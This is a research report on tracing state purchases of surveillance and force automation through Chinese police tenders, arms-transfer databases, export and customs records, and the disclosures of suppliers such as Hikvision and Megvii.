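Neither article mentions a contract or a price. An IT officer from the Hangzhou traffic police was a key member of the development team, and AsiaOne describes the project as a pilot, so the police may not have bought the robots through an ordinary tender.

Evidence from other cities is thinner. Xinhua's *Police dog meets its robot teammates* (2026), a short promotional video, shows a police dog on patrol with a robot dog and a humanoid robot in Pu'er, in southwest China. The police evidently had the machines that day, but the video doesn't show whether they use them on routine patrols.

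The most specific claim about saving labor comes from a wholesale market in Yiwu, not a police force. Sixteen robot dogs began patrolling the market in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *"World's supermarket" Yiwu gets robot security guards* (2026). The management company says a robot needs 1.5 hours to cover an area that took human guards 2.5 hours. This purchase would not appear in a search for police buyers. The robots also take over rounds from market guards, whom a ruler does not rely on to put down protests.

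### The Lianyungang police fair

In September 2026 a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security hosted a police technology fair in Lianyungang, Jiangsu province, where more than 100 companies exhibited (Zhao 2026, *Robotic dog plays officer*, in the state-run Global Times). Many of the products Zhao describes are for watching people or keeping officers out of danger. One company showed drones that take off, patrol and land on their own while streaming video to a command center. Another showed a robot that retrieves explosives under a person's remote control, which is routine modernization.

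One exhibit, a robot dog from the Chinese company Nexwise, fires a net at a person who raises a knife and has been trained to respond on its own to more than 200 scenarios, according to Tay (2026) in *How to catch a baddie*, an article in Singapore's Straits Times. If this description is accurate, it is the only machine described in this section that can detect a threat, decide to act and use force without human approval.

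Tay reports that devices such as the robot dog have already gone to 30 Chinese cities, and that Ningxia, Guangxi and the city of Zhuhai use it on their streets. If so, it is well past the stage of a trade-fair prototype. But Tay names no police buyer or contract, and does not say whether the dogs on the street can fire without an operator's approval. Tay's wording also leaves open that some of the 30 cities bought a different model. If a police force kept the net launcher under manual control, it would have bought a patrol camera with a remotely operated restraint device, which is much closer to ordinary equipment.

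Much of the other force equipment at the fair needed a human operator. Wang and Liang (2026), in *Public security tech expo in Lianyungang showcases hummingbird flying vehicles*, describe a single-seat aircraft that can carry a net launcher. The pilot chooses a target by looking at it, software locks the pilot's helmet onto it, and the pilot can then release the net. The aircraft recently went on sale to Chinese police, although neither article names a force that has bought one. Other stands had long-handled hooks and forks for pinning down a suspect, one with a nozzle for tear gas. Chinese police already use another exhibit, a grenade-shaped device that disorients people with a strobe light and a siren.

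These reporters are more reliable on what the fair displayed than on what companies had sold. The sales figures were part of the exhibitors' publicity, and Tay was in China on a program organized by the China Public Diplomacy Association.

Tay also cites China Daily figures for total Chinese spending on public security IT, which rose from 10.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 25.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 amount was only about 1.5 percent of the 1.7 trillion yuan that China probably spent on domestic security that year. This comparison is rough because the two figures may cover different agencies.

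### Humanoid robots at the Vietnamese border

In late 2025, several news outlets reported that humanoid robots would soon work at Chinese border crossings. ForkLog, citing the South China Morning Post, described a $37 million agreement with the manufacturer UBTech for robots in Fangchenggang, a coastal city bordering Vietnam. The robots would guide travelers, help manage crowds, patrol, carry out inspections and move goods.

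KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract* describes the same deal differently, as 264 million yuan of work in Fangchenggang on a center that collects data from humanoid robots and tests them, along with an AI education project. The two sums match at the exchange rate of the time. According to TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025), UBTech had won another contract in the same region a month earlier, for 126 million yuan, and its title also referred to a data collection and testing center.

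Both accounts of the Fangchenggang deal could be true, because a testing center might send some of its robots to a border crossing for a trial. But even in ForkLog's version, the customer is a robot center, not a border agency, so the 264 million yuan doesn't measure spending on border control. It also doesn't show that the robots were delivered, since KrASIA reported only that UBTech had scheduled deliveries for December.

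An award notice would identify the buyer and might list the robots separately from the building and the education project. Without one, the reports show at most a large order for humanoid robots and a plan to try some of them at the border.

### Drones and the people who fly them

Shanghai's procurement website publishes signed contracts as well as tenders, which makes police spending on drones easier to track. In the Shanghai police's *Contract for Police Drone Flight Services* (2026), a subsidiary of the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile agreed to provide a year of flights for 13.2 million yuan. The city's police aviation unit is responsible for carrying out the contract.

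The year of service began on 1 April 2026, but the two sides did not sign the contract until 16 June, so a researcher who dated the service by the signatures would be 11 weeks late. The annex listing the services is also missing from the published file. The record is therefore strong evidence of a commitment to pay for flights, but it does not show whether the drones fly themselves.

Some Shanghai police drones do need people. In a smaller contract, the Shanghai police (2025) agreed to pay another company 3.26 million yuan for drone pilots to work eight hours a day, five days a week, from November 2025 to June 2026. As in Xinjiang, new equipment created new jobs. These pilots work for a contractor, so they would not appear in a count of police officers, but like officers, they could refuse to do the work.

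The drones also depend on outside technicians. Shanghai Sanji Electronic Engineering held both the Shanghai police's 2025 contract to maintain the drones' video links (2.44 million yuan) and the 2026 contract for the mobile network that carries the video (1.28 million yuan). The network contract requires the company to continue the service after the term ends if the police haven't yet chosen a successor, which limits its ability to withdraw, at least on paper. In late 2025 the Xuhui branch of the Shanghai police also invited bids for its own drone services.

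Records from Henan province are more useful for working out what the money buys. A price list for the Zhengzhou police's drone purchase (2026) includes two aircraft from the Chinese manufacturer DJI for 160,000 yuan and the three cameras they carry for 214,300 yuan. Elsewhere in the province, China Mobile System Integration's *Itemized Bid* (2026) offered a police force a 300,000 yuan platform for controlling drones and their docking stations remotely. The platform logs who created each flight task and that person's unit, which would let a supervisor trace a flight to that person.

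The Xuchang police (2026), also in Henan, budgeted 2.62 million yuan for equipment that quickly searches large amounts of video, including a portable version for individual officers. The equipment probably saves investigators many hours of watching recordings. It would remove a chance to refuse only if the people who previously reviewed the footage could have chosen to overlook a suspect.

### Language models for police work

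Police are also buying software built on large language models, the AI behind chatbots. In July 2026 the Minhang branch of the Shanghai police (2026) invited bids for a set of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, with a budget of 1.38 million yuan. The branch cited a city police instruction that every branch build agents suited to its work. Similar tenders from other districts would therefore be weak evidence that each had independently decided it needed agents.

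Minhang wanted three agents:

- An assistant that answers officers' questions about notices and software on the internal police network.
- A system that looks for ticket touts, known in Chinese as *huangniu*, and sends warnings to officers.
- A system that builds profiles of newly recruited police officers.

An existing program analyzes video from cameras in key areas and produces data on people's movements. The ticket-tout agent would combine these data with records of known touts, grade each warning by seriousness and send it to officers. It would also write a report on where and when a suspected tout operates. Officers could start a joint operation with one click, and the system would record how they handled the case.

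That record could matter more than the detection for controlling the police, because a superior could use it to see when an officer had ignored a warning. Like the cameras in Xinjiang, it would make refusal riskier for officers without replacing them.

The profiles of new officers would draw on personnel, training and award records, and on interests and career plans that the officers enter themselves. The software would suggest suitable posts and identify weaknesses. It looks like a tool for staff development, because none of the categories in the tender concerns political reliability. A police force could add loyalty to such profiles, but nothing in the tender suggests that Minhang planned to.

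The branch's agents would call language models that already ran on the internal police network, using servers supplied by the city police. The purchase did not include the models themselves, so the price is a poor guide to what they cost.

### How to read autonomy from a specification

Words such as "unmanned" and "intelligent" appear in many police tenders and explain little. A California notice, *Public Safety UGV Supply and Integration* (2026), sought a "semi-autonomous" four-legged robot, which could mean anything from a machine that keeps its balance on stairs to one that plans its own patrol. Five questions give a more useful picture:

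1. **What does it sense?** This determines which people and events the machine can react to. A drone with a thermal camera can find someone in the dark, but may not be able to identify them.
2. **What does it decide?** Choosing a route is very different from choosing a suspect. A machine that makes only the first kind of decision replaces a driver or pilot, while one that makes the second replaces some of an officer's judgment.
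3. **Can it apply force?** A machine that only watches or warns still needs people to arrest or disperse anyone.
4. **Who must approve its actions?** Each person whose approval is necessary can refuse. A requirement for two people to approve is a stronger check than a requirement for one, unless one of them commands the other.
5. **Who can stop it?** An operator, a commander or a supplier with the power to switch the machine off has a veto, even without a role in approving what it does.

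The table applies the questions to three Shanghai documents.

| | Yangpu drone software | Minhang ticket-tout agent | Citywide drone flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of record | Tender | Tender | Signed contract |
| Senses | Live drone video, images and location | Movement data from cameras, records of known touts | Left to the missing annex |
| Decides | Flags people, vehicles, traffic violations and smoke | How serious a warning is | Left to the missing annex |
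| Force | Project summary covers flying, watching and analysis | None, officers respond | Left to the missing annex |
| Approval | Not settled by the project summary | Officers decide how to respond | Left to the missing annex |
| Stopping | Supplier may not build in a shutdown without police permission | Not specified, but police control the servers | Same restriction on the supplier, and police can end the contract for breach |

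The Yangpu tender contains the most direct statement in these records of automation replacing people. The Yangpu branch of the Shanghai police (2026) budgeted 3.2 million yuan for software to manage its drones, and one of the results it expected was *qu feishou hua*, roughly "doing without pilots". Bidders could also earn points for tools that manage pilots, so the branch evidently expected to keep some. Replacing pilots would remove people who could refuse to film a crowd, but the police would still have officers who could refuse to charge at it.

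The tender is mixed evidence on whether control would be concentrated. The branch wanted unified command and a single platform for every drone it could connect, which would put police flights under fewer people. But it also wanted a second system through which other government departments could fly routine patrols, which would add users.

Yangpu's draft contract sets detailed limits on the supplier's power over the software. The police would own the source code, and the supplier would have to train staff to run the system independently. The supplier could not leave a backdoor or, without police permission, include anything able to shut the software down. If it kept to these terms, its programmers would have much less leverage than the programmers Forethought worries about. But a programmer who planned to build in a secret loyalty would ignore the contract, so the police would still have to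 inspect the code.

These terms are weak evidence of motive. The citywide flight contract has an almost identical ban on unauthorized shutdowns, which suggests the wording is standard and that any government office might use it to protect itself in a payment dispute with a supplier.

A specification can also go out of date without a new public record. Minhang's supplier must provide three years of free maintenance, including changes to functions at the police's request. An update could add or remove an approval step, and the public might not learn of it.

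### How much of the spending is for force

Almost all the police records discussed so far concern surveillance. Other records from the Shanghai police provide some contrast. A traffic-camera contract (2026) covers 164 sites and costs 11.2 million yuan. A body-camera tender (2026) budgets 5.15 million yuan for 480 cameras and their docking stations. More than half of the cameras have 4G connections, which could let supervisors watch officers as well as the public.

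The only purchase of force equipment is the Shanghai police's riot-gear tender (2026), with a budget of 1.95 million yuan. The police wanted 624 riot shields, 245 helmets, 282 long batons and 890 forks for restraining people, some designed to pin the legs or waist. Every item needs an officer to wear or hold it, so a ruler who relied on this equipment would need as many willing people as before.

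US notices for ground robots are harder to classify. The US Marshals Service, which hunts fugitives, sought three robot kits for its South Dakota district in August 2026, according to Starbridge's *USMS FY26 D73 Ground Robot* (2026). It had issued another notice for ground robots in May, *USMS FY26 D08 Ground Robots* (2026). The South Dakota robots are meant to support arrests, which could mean looking around a building before officers enter. The available descriptions of these two purchases and the California robot dog don't establish whether the machines are only for observation.

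The next table groups the 18 purchases that have a tender, bid or contract. It leaves out the Hangzhou robots, the net-firing dog and the humanoid robots because this report includes no published record of police buying them.

| What the purchase is for | Purchases | Known value in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Watching, warning and recording | 12 | 44.5 million |
| Force | 1 | 1.9 million |
| Ground robots with an unclear role | 3 | Not stated |
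| Police clothing | 2 | 28.6 million |

Excluding clothing, 12 of the 16 purchases (75 percent) are for watching, warning or recording, and one (6 percent) is for force. Among those with a known price, watching accounts for about 96 percent of the money. The totals are approximate because they mix budgets with contract prices, and the Zhengzhou figure covers only the aircraft, batteries and cameras at the top of the price list.

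These proportions come from only 18 records, of which 12 are from Shanghai, three from Henan and three from the United States. The records include no US border towers or European border drones, and nothing bought by a Gulf state, Russia or Iran, so they can't show how those governments divide their spending. They would also underrepresent weapons if police bought them through channels that don't publish notices.

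Still, two clothing tenders in the set give some reason to doubt that machines are displacing Shanghai's police. Together they are worth more than all the city's drone purchases with a known price, which total about 23.4 million yuan. One tender (2026) is for 46,278 sets of uniforms for front-line officers. In the other, the Pudong branch of the Shanghai police (2026) budgeted 10.33 million yuan for auxiliary police clothing, citing both new and replacement needs. Uniforms wear out, and one officer may receive several sets, so neither tender measures the size of the force. But a police department that expected to need far fewer people would have little reason to keep buying clothing on this scale.

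## What arms transfer databases and export records cover

When a government publishes no police tenders, its purchases from abroad may still be documented, because the seller's country often records exports. The best-known collections of these records were built to track weapons for war, so they cover armored vehicles and armed drones far better than tear gas, cameras or patrol robots.

### The SIPRI database

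The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) maintains a database of international deals in major weapons since 1950. According to its *Sources and methods*, SIPRI includes a deal only when it has reliable information that someone has placed an order or that deliveries have begun. It uses open sources such as trade magazines, company reports and national export reports, and makes cautious estimates where these are incomplete or conflict. Each entry gives the type of weapon, the numbers ordered and delivered, and the years. Entries have no field for how autonomously the weapon operates, though a comment may mention its intended use.

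SIPRI's arms transfers database counts equipment only if it has a military purpose and goes from one country to another for use by armed forces, intelligence agencies or paramilitary forces, which for SIPRI include "some police forces". The database includes leases of at least three months but excludes weapons supplied for evaluation, so it would miss a trial of a foreign security robot.

Armored vehicles are the category most relevant to crowd control. SIPRI covers all vehicles with integral armor except very lightly protected ones, and its list of abbreviations includes one for "internal security vehicle". It also covers surveillance sensors with a range of at least 25 kilometers, which could include some equipment for watching borders. It leaves out trucks, small arms, ammunition and support equipment, so it excludes tear gas, batons, shields and street cameras, and probably most water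 cannon, which manufacturers usually build on truck chassis.

SIPRI counts drones, armed or not, if they weigh at least 20 kilograms when loaded. The small camera drones that police commonly fly are much lighter. SIPRI does not mention uncrewed ground vehicles in its definitions. An armored one could count as an armored vehicle, but a robot dog with a net launcher would not.

SIPRI measures the volume of deliveries in its own unit, the trend-indicator value (TIV). SIPRI bases the TIV on the known production costs of a core set of weapons and values other weapons by comparing their size, performance, electronics and age with those of the core set. A used weapon gets 40 percent of the value of a new one, or 66 percent if the supplier has significantly refurbished it.

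value of a delivery = number of items × TIV of one item

In 2021 Italy delivered 50 second-hand Centauro armored vehicles, which carry large guns, to Jordan. SIPRI values a new Centauro at 2.25 million TIV and a used one at 0.9 million, so the delivery added 45 million to Jordan's import total. A single new Rafale fighter jet would have added 55 million. Because the totals mostly reflect preparations for war, anyone studying domestic coercion needs the list of deals. SIPRI also warns against comparing TIV figures with military spending or sales values, so they can't be set against a police budget.

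### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly created the Register in 1991 and asks governments to report their arms imports and exports every year. It has seven categories of major weapons, from battle tanks to missile launchers, and governments can add small arms. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the world's arms trade by volume appears in the Register, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. Most governments do not, and UNODA (2026) counted reports from 75 of 193 member states in 2025 and 71 in 2024. Riot gear has no category, so the high coverage by volume doesn't help someone looking for transfers of it.

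Armed drones do have a place. A United Nations expert group recommended in 2016 that the category for combat aircraft include them. UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems* gives separate definitions for two kinds:

- A fixed-wing drone counts if someone has designed, equipped or modified it to attack targets with missiles, bombs, guns or other "weapons of destruction".
- A drone with rotors counts if it can attack with certain kinds of weapon and has an integrated fire control and aiming system.

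A drone that only films a crowd meets neither definition. A quadcopter that drops tear gas probably wouldn't meet either one, because it can release a canister without a fire control system.

In UNODA's list of categories for the UN Register of Conventional Arms, only the two for aircraft explicitly include uncrewed systems. A government might choose to report an armed ground robot as an armored combat vehicle, but the category's name doesn't make clear whether uncrewed vehicles count. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found that most armed uncrewed vessels fall outside the Register's categories for technical reasons, so governments don't report them.

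On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly decided to adapt the Register's scope, following recommendations from the Secretary-General, and the definitions of armed drones above may predate that decision. Russia had told a United Nations committee in October that it was skeptical about widening the scope. UNODA's note to governments in February 2026 still refers to seven main categories, which suggests that the decision did not create a separate one for ground robots.

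The Register also invites governments to report weapons they buy from their own manufacturers. This is the only part of these international systems that could show domestic purchases, but reporting is voluntary and covers the same kinds of weapons.

### Arms Trade Treaty reports

The Arms Trade Treaty, adopted in 2013, requires members to report annually on exports and imports in the Register's seven categories, plus small arms. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, found that members had submitted only 70 of the 115 required reports for 2025 by late August 2026. About 30 percent of those 70 were not public, so the public could read reports from roughly 49 governments, fewer than half of those that owed one.

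Some states have joined the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) without becoming more transparent. China, for example, had filed every required report as of October 2025 but made none public, according to *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett 2025).

*ATT Scope* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition Control Arms to an Arms Trade Treaty working group, warns that autonomous weapons and some uncrewed systems may remain outside the treaty's controls, depending on how each state interprets them. Some governments already include drones. Australia's report for 2024, for example, gave the value, but not the number, of uncrewed combat aircraft it sent to Ukraine.

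Governments can also report more than the treaty requires. The Dominican Republic listed imports of tear gas and armor under its own national categories for 2024. Entries like these are useful for studying one country, but another country that lists no tear gas may have bought just as much.

### Finding a purchase in the seller's figures

When a buyer keeps a purchase out of its public reports, researchers can look for the same deal among the seller's exports. SIPRI's database can list deals by supplier or recipient, so a search for Russian deliveries also finds purchases by China. In 2021 Russia delivered 200 D-30 engines to China for H-6K bombers and Y-20 transport planes that China designed and built itself. At 3 million TIV each, the engines total 600 million TIV.

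The method misses domestic purchases. In this example, the database includes the engines because they crossed a border, but not the finished aircraft, which China bought from its own factories.

A deal can also be missing from both the buyer's and the seller's public reports. The Czech Republic's treaty report for 2024 leaves out imports from other EU countries, on the grounds that those countries list them as exports. But by October 2025 France had not filed its 2024 report and Slovakia had filed its own privately, so a Czech purchase from either country would not have appeared in either government's public treaty reports.

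Even when both sides publish, their figures may measure different things. The treaty lets governments report either authorized or actual exports. Of the 22 countries that publicly reported exporting major weapons in 2024, Stohl and Bramlett found that 12 gave actual exports, four gave authorizations, three mixed the two, and three didn't specify. Norway listed some buyers only as "multiple states", so its report doesn't show which countries bought those weapons.

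### Export licenses for crowd-control goods

Export license records can be more relevant to policing than arms transfer databases, because many governments require a license to sell tear gas and other riot equipment abroad. A license shows what a government allowed a company to sell. Germany notes in its treaty report that its published licenses give maximum quantities, can run for more than a year and may be extended. Annual license totals could therefore overstate deliveries or place them in the wrong year.

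Changes in export policy can also look like changes in demand. In November 2019 the United States banned export licenses for tear gas, rubber bullets, water cannon and similar items bound for the Hong Kong police. US license figures for these sales should be zero from then on, however much the police bought elsewhere. Comparing countries is also hard, because governments use different lists of what counts as arms and, as SIPRI notes, have no agreed method for collecting the data.

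The EU has two sets of reports on goods that matter more to police than to armies. One comes from its 2019 anti-torture regulation, which bans trade in equipment whose only practical use is execution or torture. The regulation also requires authorization to export goods that have legitimate uses but could be used for torture, such as leg irons, electric shock weapons and pepper spray. Member states report the applications they received, the goods and destinations involved, and their decisions, and the European Commission compiles the results. One controlled item is a device fixed to a wall or ceiling that releases an irritant by remote control. It is unusually relevant to automation that replaces the need for loyal personnel, because it lets someone use force on people in a room without sending in guards, although the operator can still refuse.

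The other reports come from the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They include license applications for cyber-surveillance technology, by item and destination. The regulation defines this technology as specially designed to monitor people covertly by extracting, collecting or analyzing data from information and telecommunications systems. Phone interception equipment fits that definition, but a camera in plain view on a street corner usually does not. Neither regulation requires an export authorization for ordinary sales within the EU, so a French police force's purchase from a German company would not appear in the reports.

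### Customs codes

Customs records cover civilian goods as well as weapons. Most countries classify trade with the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes, and some also use it for arms. Japan's treaty report for 2024 includes tables of small arms exports and imports sorted by these codes.

The Harmonized System has had a heading for uncrewed aircraft, 8806, since 2022. It sorts most drones by weight and separates those that can fly only by remote control from the rest. Import records could therefore show a country moving toward drones that need less piloting, but this would be weak evidence of anything unusual, because many ordinary camera drones can follow a preset route. Ground robots have no comparable heading, and surveillance cameras share heading 8525 with other cameras.

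Published customs statistics do not identify the buyer. A shipment of 1,000 drones could be for police, farmers or film crews. Researchers would need a tender, a company record or a shipping document to connect it to a security force.

### US technology in Chinese police forces

Recorded Future found US exports in Chinese procurement records. Its researcher, Zoe Haver, concluded that US export controls very likely did not apply to much of the technology, so it would not have appeared in export license data.

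Resellers handled many of the sales. One Beijing distributor in the network of Ryan Technologies, a California company, appeared in at least 144 Chinese government procurement records between 2008 and 2022 and won 103 of the contracts. Most of its clients were police. In Xinjiang, police appear to have bought at least 481 hard drives made by Seagate and Western Digital in the first half of 2022, some of them designed for surveillance. Hard drives are ordinary exports, and these purchases are informative only because the buyers were police and the drives accompanied camera equipment.

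A seller's promise to stop sales can also be poor evidence of what a buyer receives. The US company Thermo Fisher Scientific said in February 2019 that it would stop selling its DNA equipment in Xinjiang. In September 2020, police in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, chose a local company to supply 2.73 million yuan of Thermo Fisher testing kits and other materials, which came through Thermo Fisher's Chinese subsidiary.

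A state-owned company in Chongqing bought the US helicopter manufacturer Enstrom in 2012, and Enstrom began shipping kits to China for assembly. In customs data, these kits could look like trade between two parts of one business. Haver found no police tenders for the helicopters but did find maintenance contracts, one of which showed that Chongqing's police had bought Enstroms in 2013 and 2016 for missions including riot control. The police also stated that only one company in China was qualified to maintain them. The purchase therefore made the police depend on a company that could ground the helicopters by refusing to do the work.

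Chinese police often had to justify buying foreign products, and their explanations are a useful source on what domestic industry could not yet supply. In 2021, police in Jinhua wanted a US night vision device for sniper rifles because Chinese ones had performed worse in tests. An officer still has to fire a rifle fitted with such a device. The study mainly shows that Chinese police depended on foreign suppliers for components and specialized tools. It contains little evidence that they were importing machines to replace officers.

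### The Carnegie index of AI surveillance

Researchers have also tried to map surveillance technology country by country. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2019, covered 176 countries and found that at least 75 were using AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and US companies 32. An updated index in 2022 counted 97 of 179 countries.

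The index is now mainly of historical interest. It recorded whether a country had certain technologies, such as facial recognition or smart policing, but not how much it had bought or how many staff the systems needed. A country with one trial in its capital could count the same as one with cameras in every town. Democracies were also heavy users, so a country's inclusion is little evidence of how its government intended to use the equipment. The index also covered only surveillance, not the use of force.

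### Which categories could reveal machines that use force

Only a few categories in these records could directly reveal a government importing machines to use force at home.

| Category | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drones in SIPRI's database and the UN Register | A security force acquiring aircraft that can attack without a crew on board | Armies buy the same drones for war |
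| Armored vehicles in SIPRI's database | Possibly an armored ground robot, if the entry describes it as uncrewed | Nearly all the vehicles need crews |
| Remote-controlled irritant devices in EU anti-torture reports | Equipment that lets an operator use force from another room | Covers only exports from the EU |
| National categories in Arms Trade Treaty reports | Crowd-control goods that a government chose to list | Few governments add them |

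Transfers of armed drones are the most promising evidence in these records, particularly if the recipient is an interior ministry or a presidential guard with no role in fighting foreign enemies. But a remotely piloted drone still needs someone willing to fire, and the records seldom describe how the drone is controlled. They also miss the light drones and wheeled or legged robots that a police force would be more likely to use against a crowd.

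For large producers, even a perfect record of the arms trade would miss most purchases. China's imports of major arms fell 72 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25 as it turned to domestic production, according to the Takshashila Institution's *New Trends in Arms Transfers*, which draws on SIPRI data. Measuring China's purchases by its imports would therefore wrongly suggest that it was arming far less. Chinese police can buy drones, cameras and robots from domestic companies, so domestic tenders are a better source on these purchases than trade records. Trade records are more useful for studying a small state that imports its police equipment, unless its supplier is China, whose treaty reports are private. In that case, the importing country's customs figures may be the best remaining evidence.

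## What sellers disclose about their police customers

Export records seldom identify the police force that bought a product, but the seller knows who its customer is. Publicly traded companies must publish accounts and announce important events, and most companies also advertise. These sources can provide details missing from tenders, such as how much of a supplier's revenue comes from the state, how long it expects to earn money from maintenance, and who runs the equipment after delivery.

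Companies write disclosures for investors, regulators and customers, so a researcher has to consider who checked each one and why the company might distort it. The table lists them roughly from the most thoroughly checked to the least.

| Disclosure | Who checks it | Reason to overstate | Reason to understate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | Outside accountants | Attracting investors | Keeping controversial customers out of view |
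| Share prospectus | Accountants, the banks selling the shares, the exchange | Getting a higher price for the shares | Avoiding awkward questions before the sale |
| Stock exchange notice | Directors, who are liable for errors | Good news can raise the share price | Making bad news look minor |
| Sustainability report | Varies, but the financial audit doesn't cover it | Looking responsible | Keeping attention off police customers |
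| Brochures, questionnaires, interviews | Usually nobody | Winning customers | Protecting trade secrets |
| Leaked internal files | Reporters, after the leak | Impressing managers | Leaving no record of a risky sale |

### Hikvision's project in Moyu

Hikvision, the world's largest supplier of surveillance equipment, won at least five security contracts in Xinjiang in 2017, worth 1.85 billion yuan in total. In the AFP report *Chinese firms cash in on Xinjiang's growing police state*, Dooley (2018) took these figures from an industry website with links to the government.

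One of the contracts, worth 309 million yuan, was in Moyu, a poor rural county of 530,000 people. The tender described a network of about 35,000 cameras, or about one for every 15 residents. They would cover schools, streets, offices and 967 mosques, where officials wanted to check that imams kept to a government script. The winning bidder would also supply six video monitoring systems for re-education centers.

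Moyu financed the cameras through a public-private partnership (PPP), in which the company funds much of the construction and the government repays it later with a return. Outside investment covered about 85 percent of the project, and the county offered Hikvision a return of 8 percent a year, which it hoped to pay partly with traffic fines from the new cameras. Some 260 million yuan of surveillance spending could therefore be missing from the county's 2017 budget and appear over the following years as payments to a supplier. Moyu's personnel share for 2017 might then make the police look less reliant on machines than they were.

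### What the audited accounts contain

The five contracts were large for Xinjiang but made up little of Hikvision's business. Even if the company had earned all 1.85 billion yuan in 2017, the contracts would have accounted for only 4.4 percent of its revenue. Hikvision's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists no "other significant contracts" for the year. Deloitte audited the financial statements, but an audit is meant to check whether investors can trust the company's figures, and a contract can greatly affect the people of Moyu while barely changing those figures.

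The Xinjiang projects appear elsewhere in the report, in a list of subsidiaries whose debts Hikvision was prepared to guarantee. Five of these subsidiaries are named after Urumqi and the counties of Moyu, Pishan, Luopu and Yutian. Hikvision capped each guarantee at between 300 and 500 million yuan, and none of the five subsidiaries used theirs in 2018. The caps are not contract prices, but their sum of 1.75 billion yuan suggests that these subsidiaries held the five contracts in Dooley's total.

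The list also provides leads outside Xinjiang. The name of a subsidiary in Xi'an, which has a cap of 600 million yuan, includes *Xueliang*, the Chinese term for Project Sharp Eyes. According to a note below the list, China Electronics Technology Group, the state-owned company that controls Hikvision, had guaranteed Hikvision's work on a project called "Safe Chongqing", which covered 41 districts and counties. A researcher could search for these names to find tenders that a keyword search had missed.

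Sellers' revenue figures by type of customer, which tenders can't provide, don't necessarily isolate sales to police. In 2018 Hikvision reorganized its main business in China into three groups, for public bodies, large enterprises and smaller businesses. In 2024 its overseas sales and newer product lines together brought in more than the three groups combined for the first time, according to Hikvision's *Annual/Quarterly Financial Reports*. The public group therefore accounted for less than half of that year's revenue of 92.5 billion yuan. Because that group also serves customers other than police, this is only an upper limit on what Hikvision earned from police through it.

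Companies also use annual reports to reassure investors. Hikvision's *2017 年度报告*, which covers the year it won the Xinjiang projects, describes the company as consistently cautious about PPPs and warns that local governments might become less able to pay. The warning was reasonable, since Moyu was already spending more than three times its revenue on public security, but investors would not have learned from it that Hikvision had just agreed to finance cameras there.

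### Checking Megvii's prospectus

A company must describe its business in a prospectus when it first sells shares to the public. Megvii, whose facial recognition software the Shawan police study proposed, filed one in Hong Kong in August 2019. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup were the lead underwriters, the banks in charge of selling the shares, according to Yicai Global's *Megvii Files for USD1 Billion Hong Kong IPO*. Megvii later applied to list in Shanghai instead. Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post that the exchange's listing committee approved the application but asked for more detail on the company's core technology and business outlook.

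Beraja and colleagues, who counted the software that police suppliers produced, compared the software releases listed in Megvii's prospectus with their data from an official software register. All 103 releases were in the register. This is good evidence that Megvii had not invented products to impress investors, and that the register was fairly complete, at least for this company. It does not show that the software worked or that any police force bought it.

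Megvii's reported revenue for 2018 is less reassuring because it differs between the company's two prospectuses. *MEGVII Files Prospectus at Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (Zhou, 2019) gives the Hong Kong figure as 1,426.9 million yuan. China Daily, citing the Shanghai prospectus, reported 854 million, which is 40 percent less. Different accounting rules, or a change in which businesses Megvii counted, could explain the gap. But if Megvii had earned 100 million yuan from police that year, that would have been 7 percent of its revenue by the first figure and 12 percent by the second.

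### What Hikvision disclosed under sanctions

Companies must announce some events before an outside accountant can examine them. Omissions are a bigger problem than unaudited numbers, which can still be reliable. In February 2018 Hikvision published *2017 年度业绩快报* (2018), a preview of its annual results that only its internal auditors had checked. The revenue figure differed from the audited one by 0.03 percent.

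In 2023 the United States cited the protection of human rights when it added the five Xinjiang project companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them (Wang, *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist*). In December 2024 Hikvision announced that it had ended all five contracts (Reuters, 2024).

Hikvision's *关于终止五个 PPP 项目合同的公告* (2024), an announcement of less than two pages, confirms that a subsidiary won five "safe city" projects by open tender in 2017, finished building them in 2018, and agreed to maintain them for 10 to 20 years. When AFP asked about the Moyu project in 2018, a company representative would say only that it was "continuing" and "secret".

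Hikvision gave no prices and no reason for ending the contracts. Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang* reports that the Financial Times estimated their combined value in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which is consistent with 1.85 billion yuan. Hikvision said that ending them would have no material effect on its results, which is plausible because their total value equaled 2 percent of its 2024 revenue.

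Sanctions are the obvious explanation for the exit, but another possibility is that local governments could not pay. Hikvision attributed the decision only to the contract terms and talks between the parties, and said the project companies would settle their remaining debts. Its competitor Dahua announced later that month that it was leaving five of its own Xinjiang projects, but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *China's Dahua Technology to exit projects in Xinjiang*.

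### Who runs the cameras after delivery

According to the 2024 notice, Hikvision had set up the five project companies jointly with investment companies belonging to the local governments, and Hikvision held the controlling stake. The project companies managed and maintained the camera networks, so for about six years the authorities in Moyu needed the cooperation of a company they did not control, as well as that of their own police.

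Five state-owned corporations together hold more than 40 percent of Hikvision's shares, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series*. A county government might have had trouble replacing Hikvision or forcing it to comply, but the central government could pressure it through these owners.

The cameras may still be running after the exit, since the counties could have taken over the systems themselves or hired another contractor. The notice doesn't specify whether they did. To find out how many people could now refuse to keep the network running, a researcher would have to look for new maintenance tenders or technical jobs in those counties.

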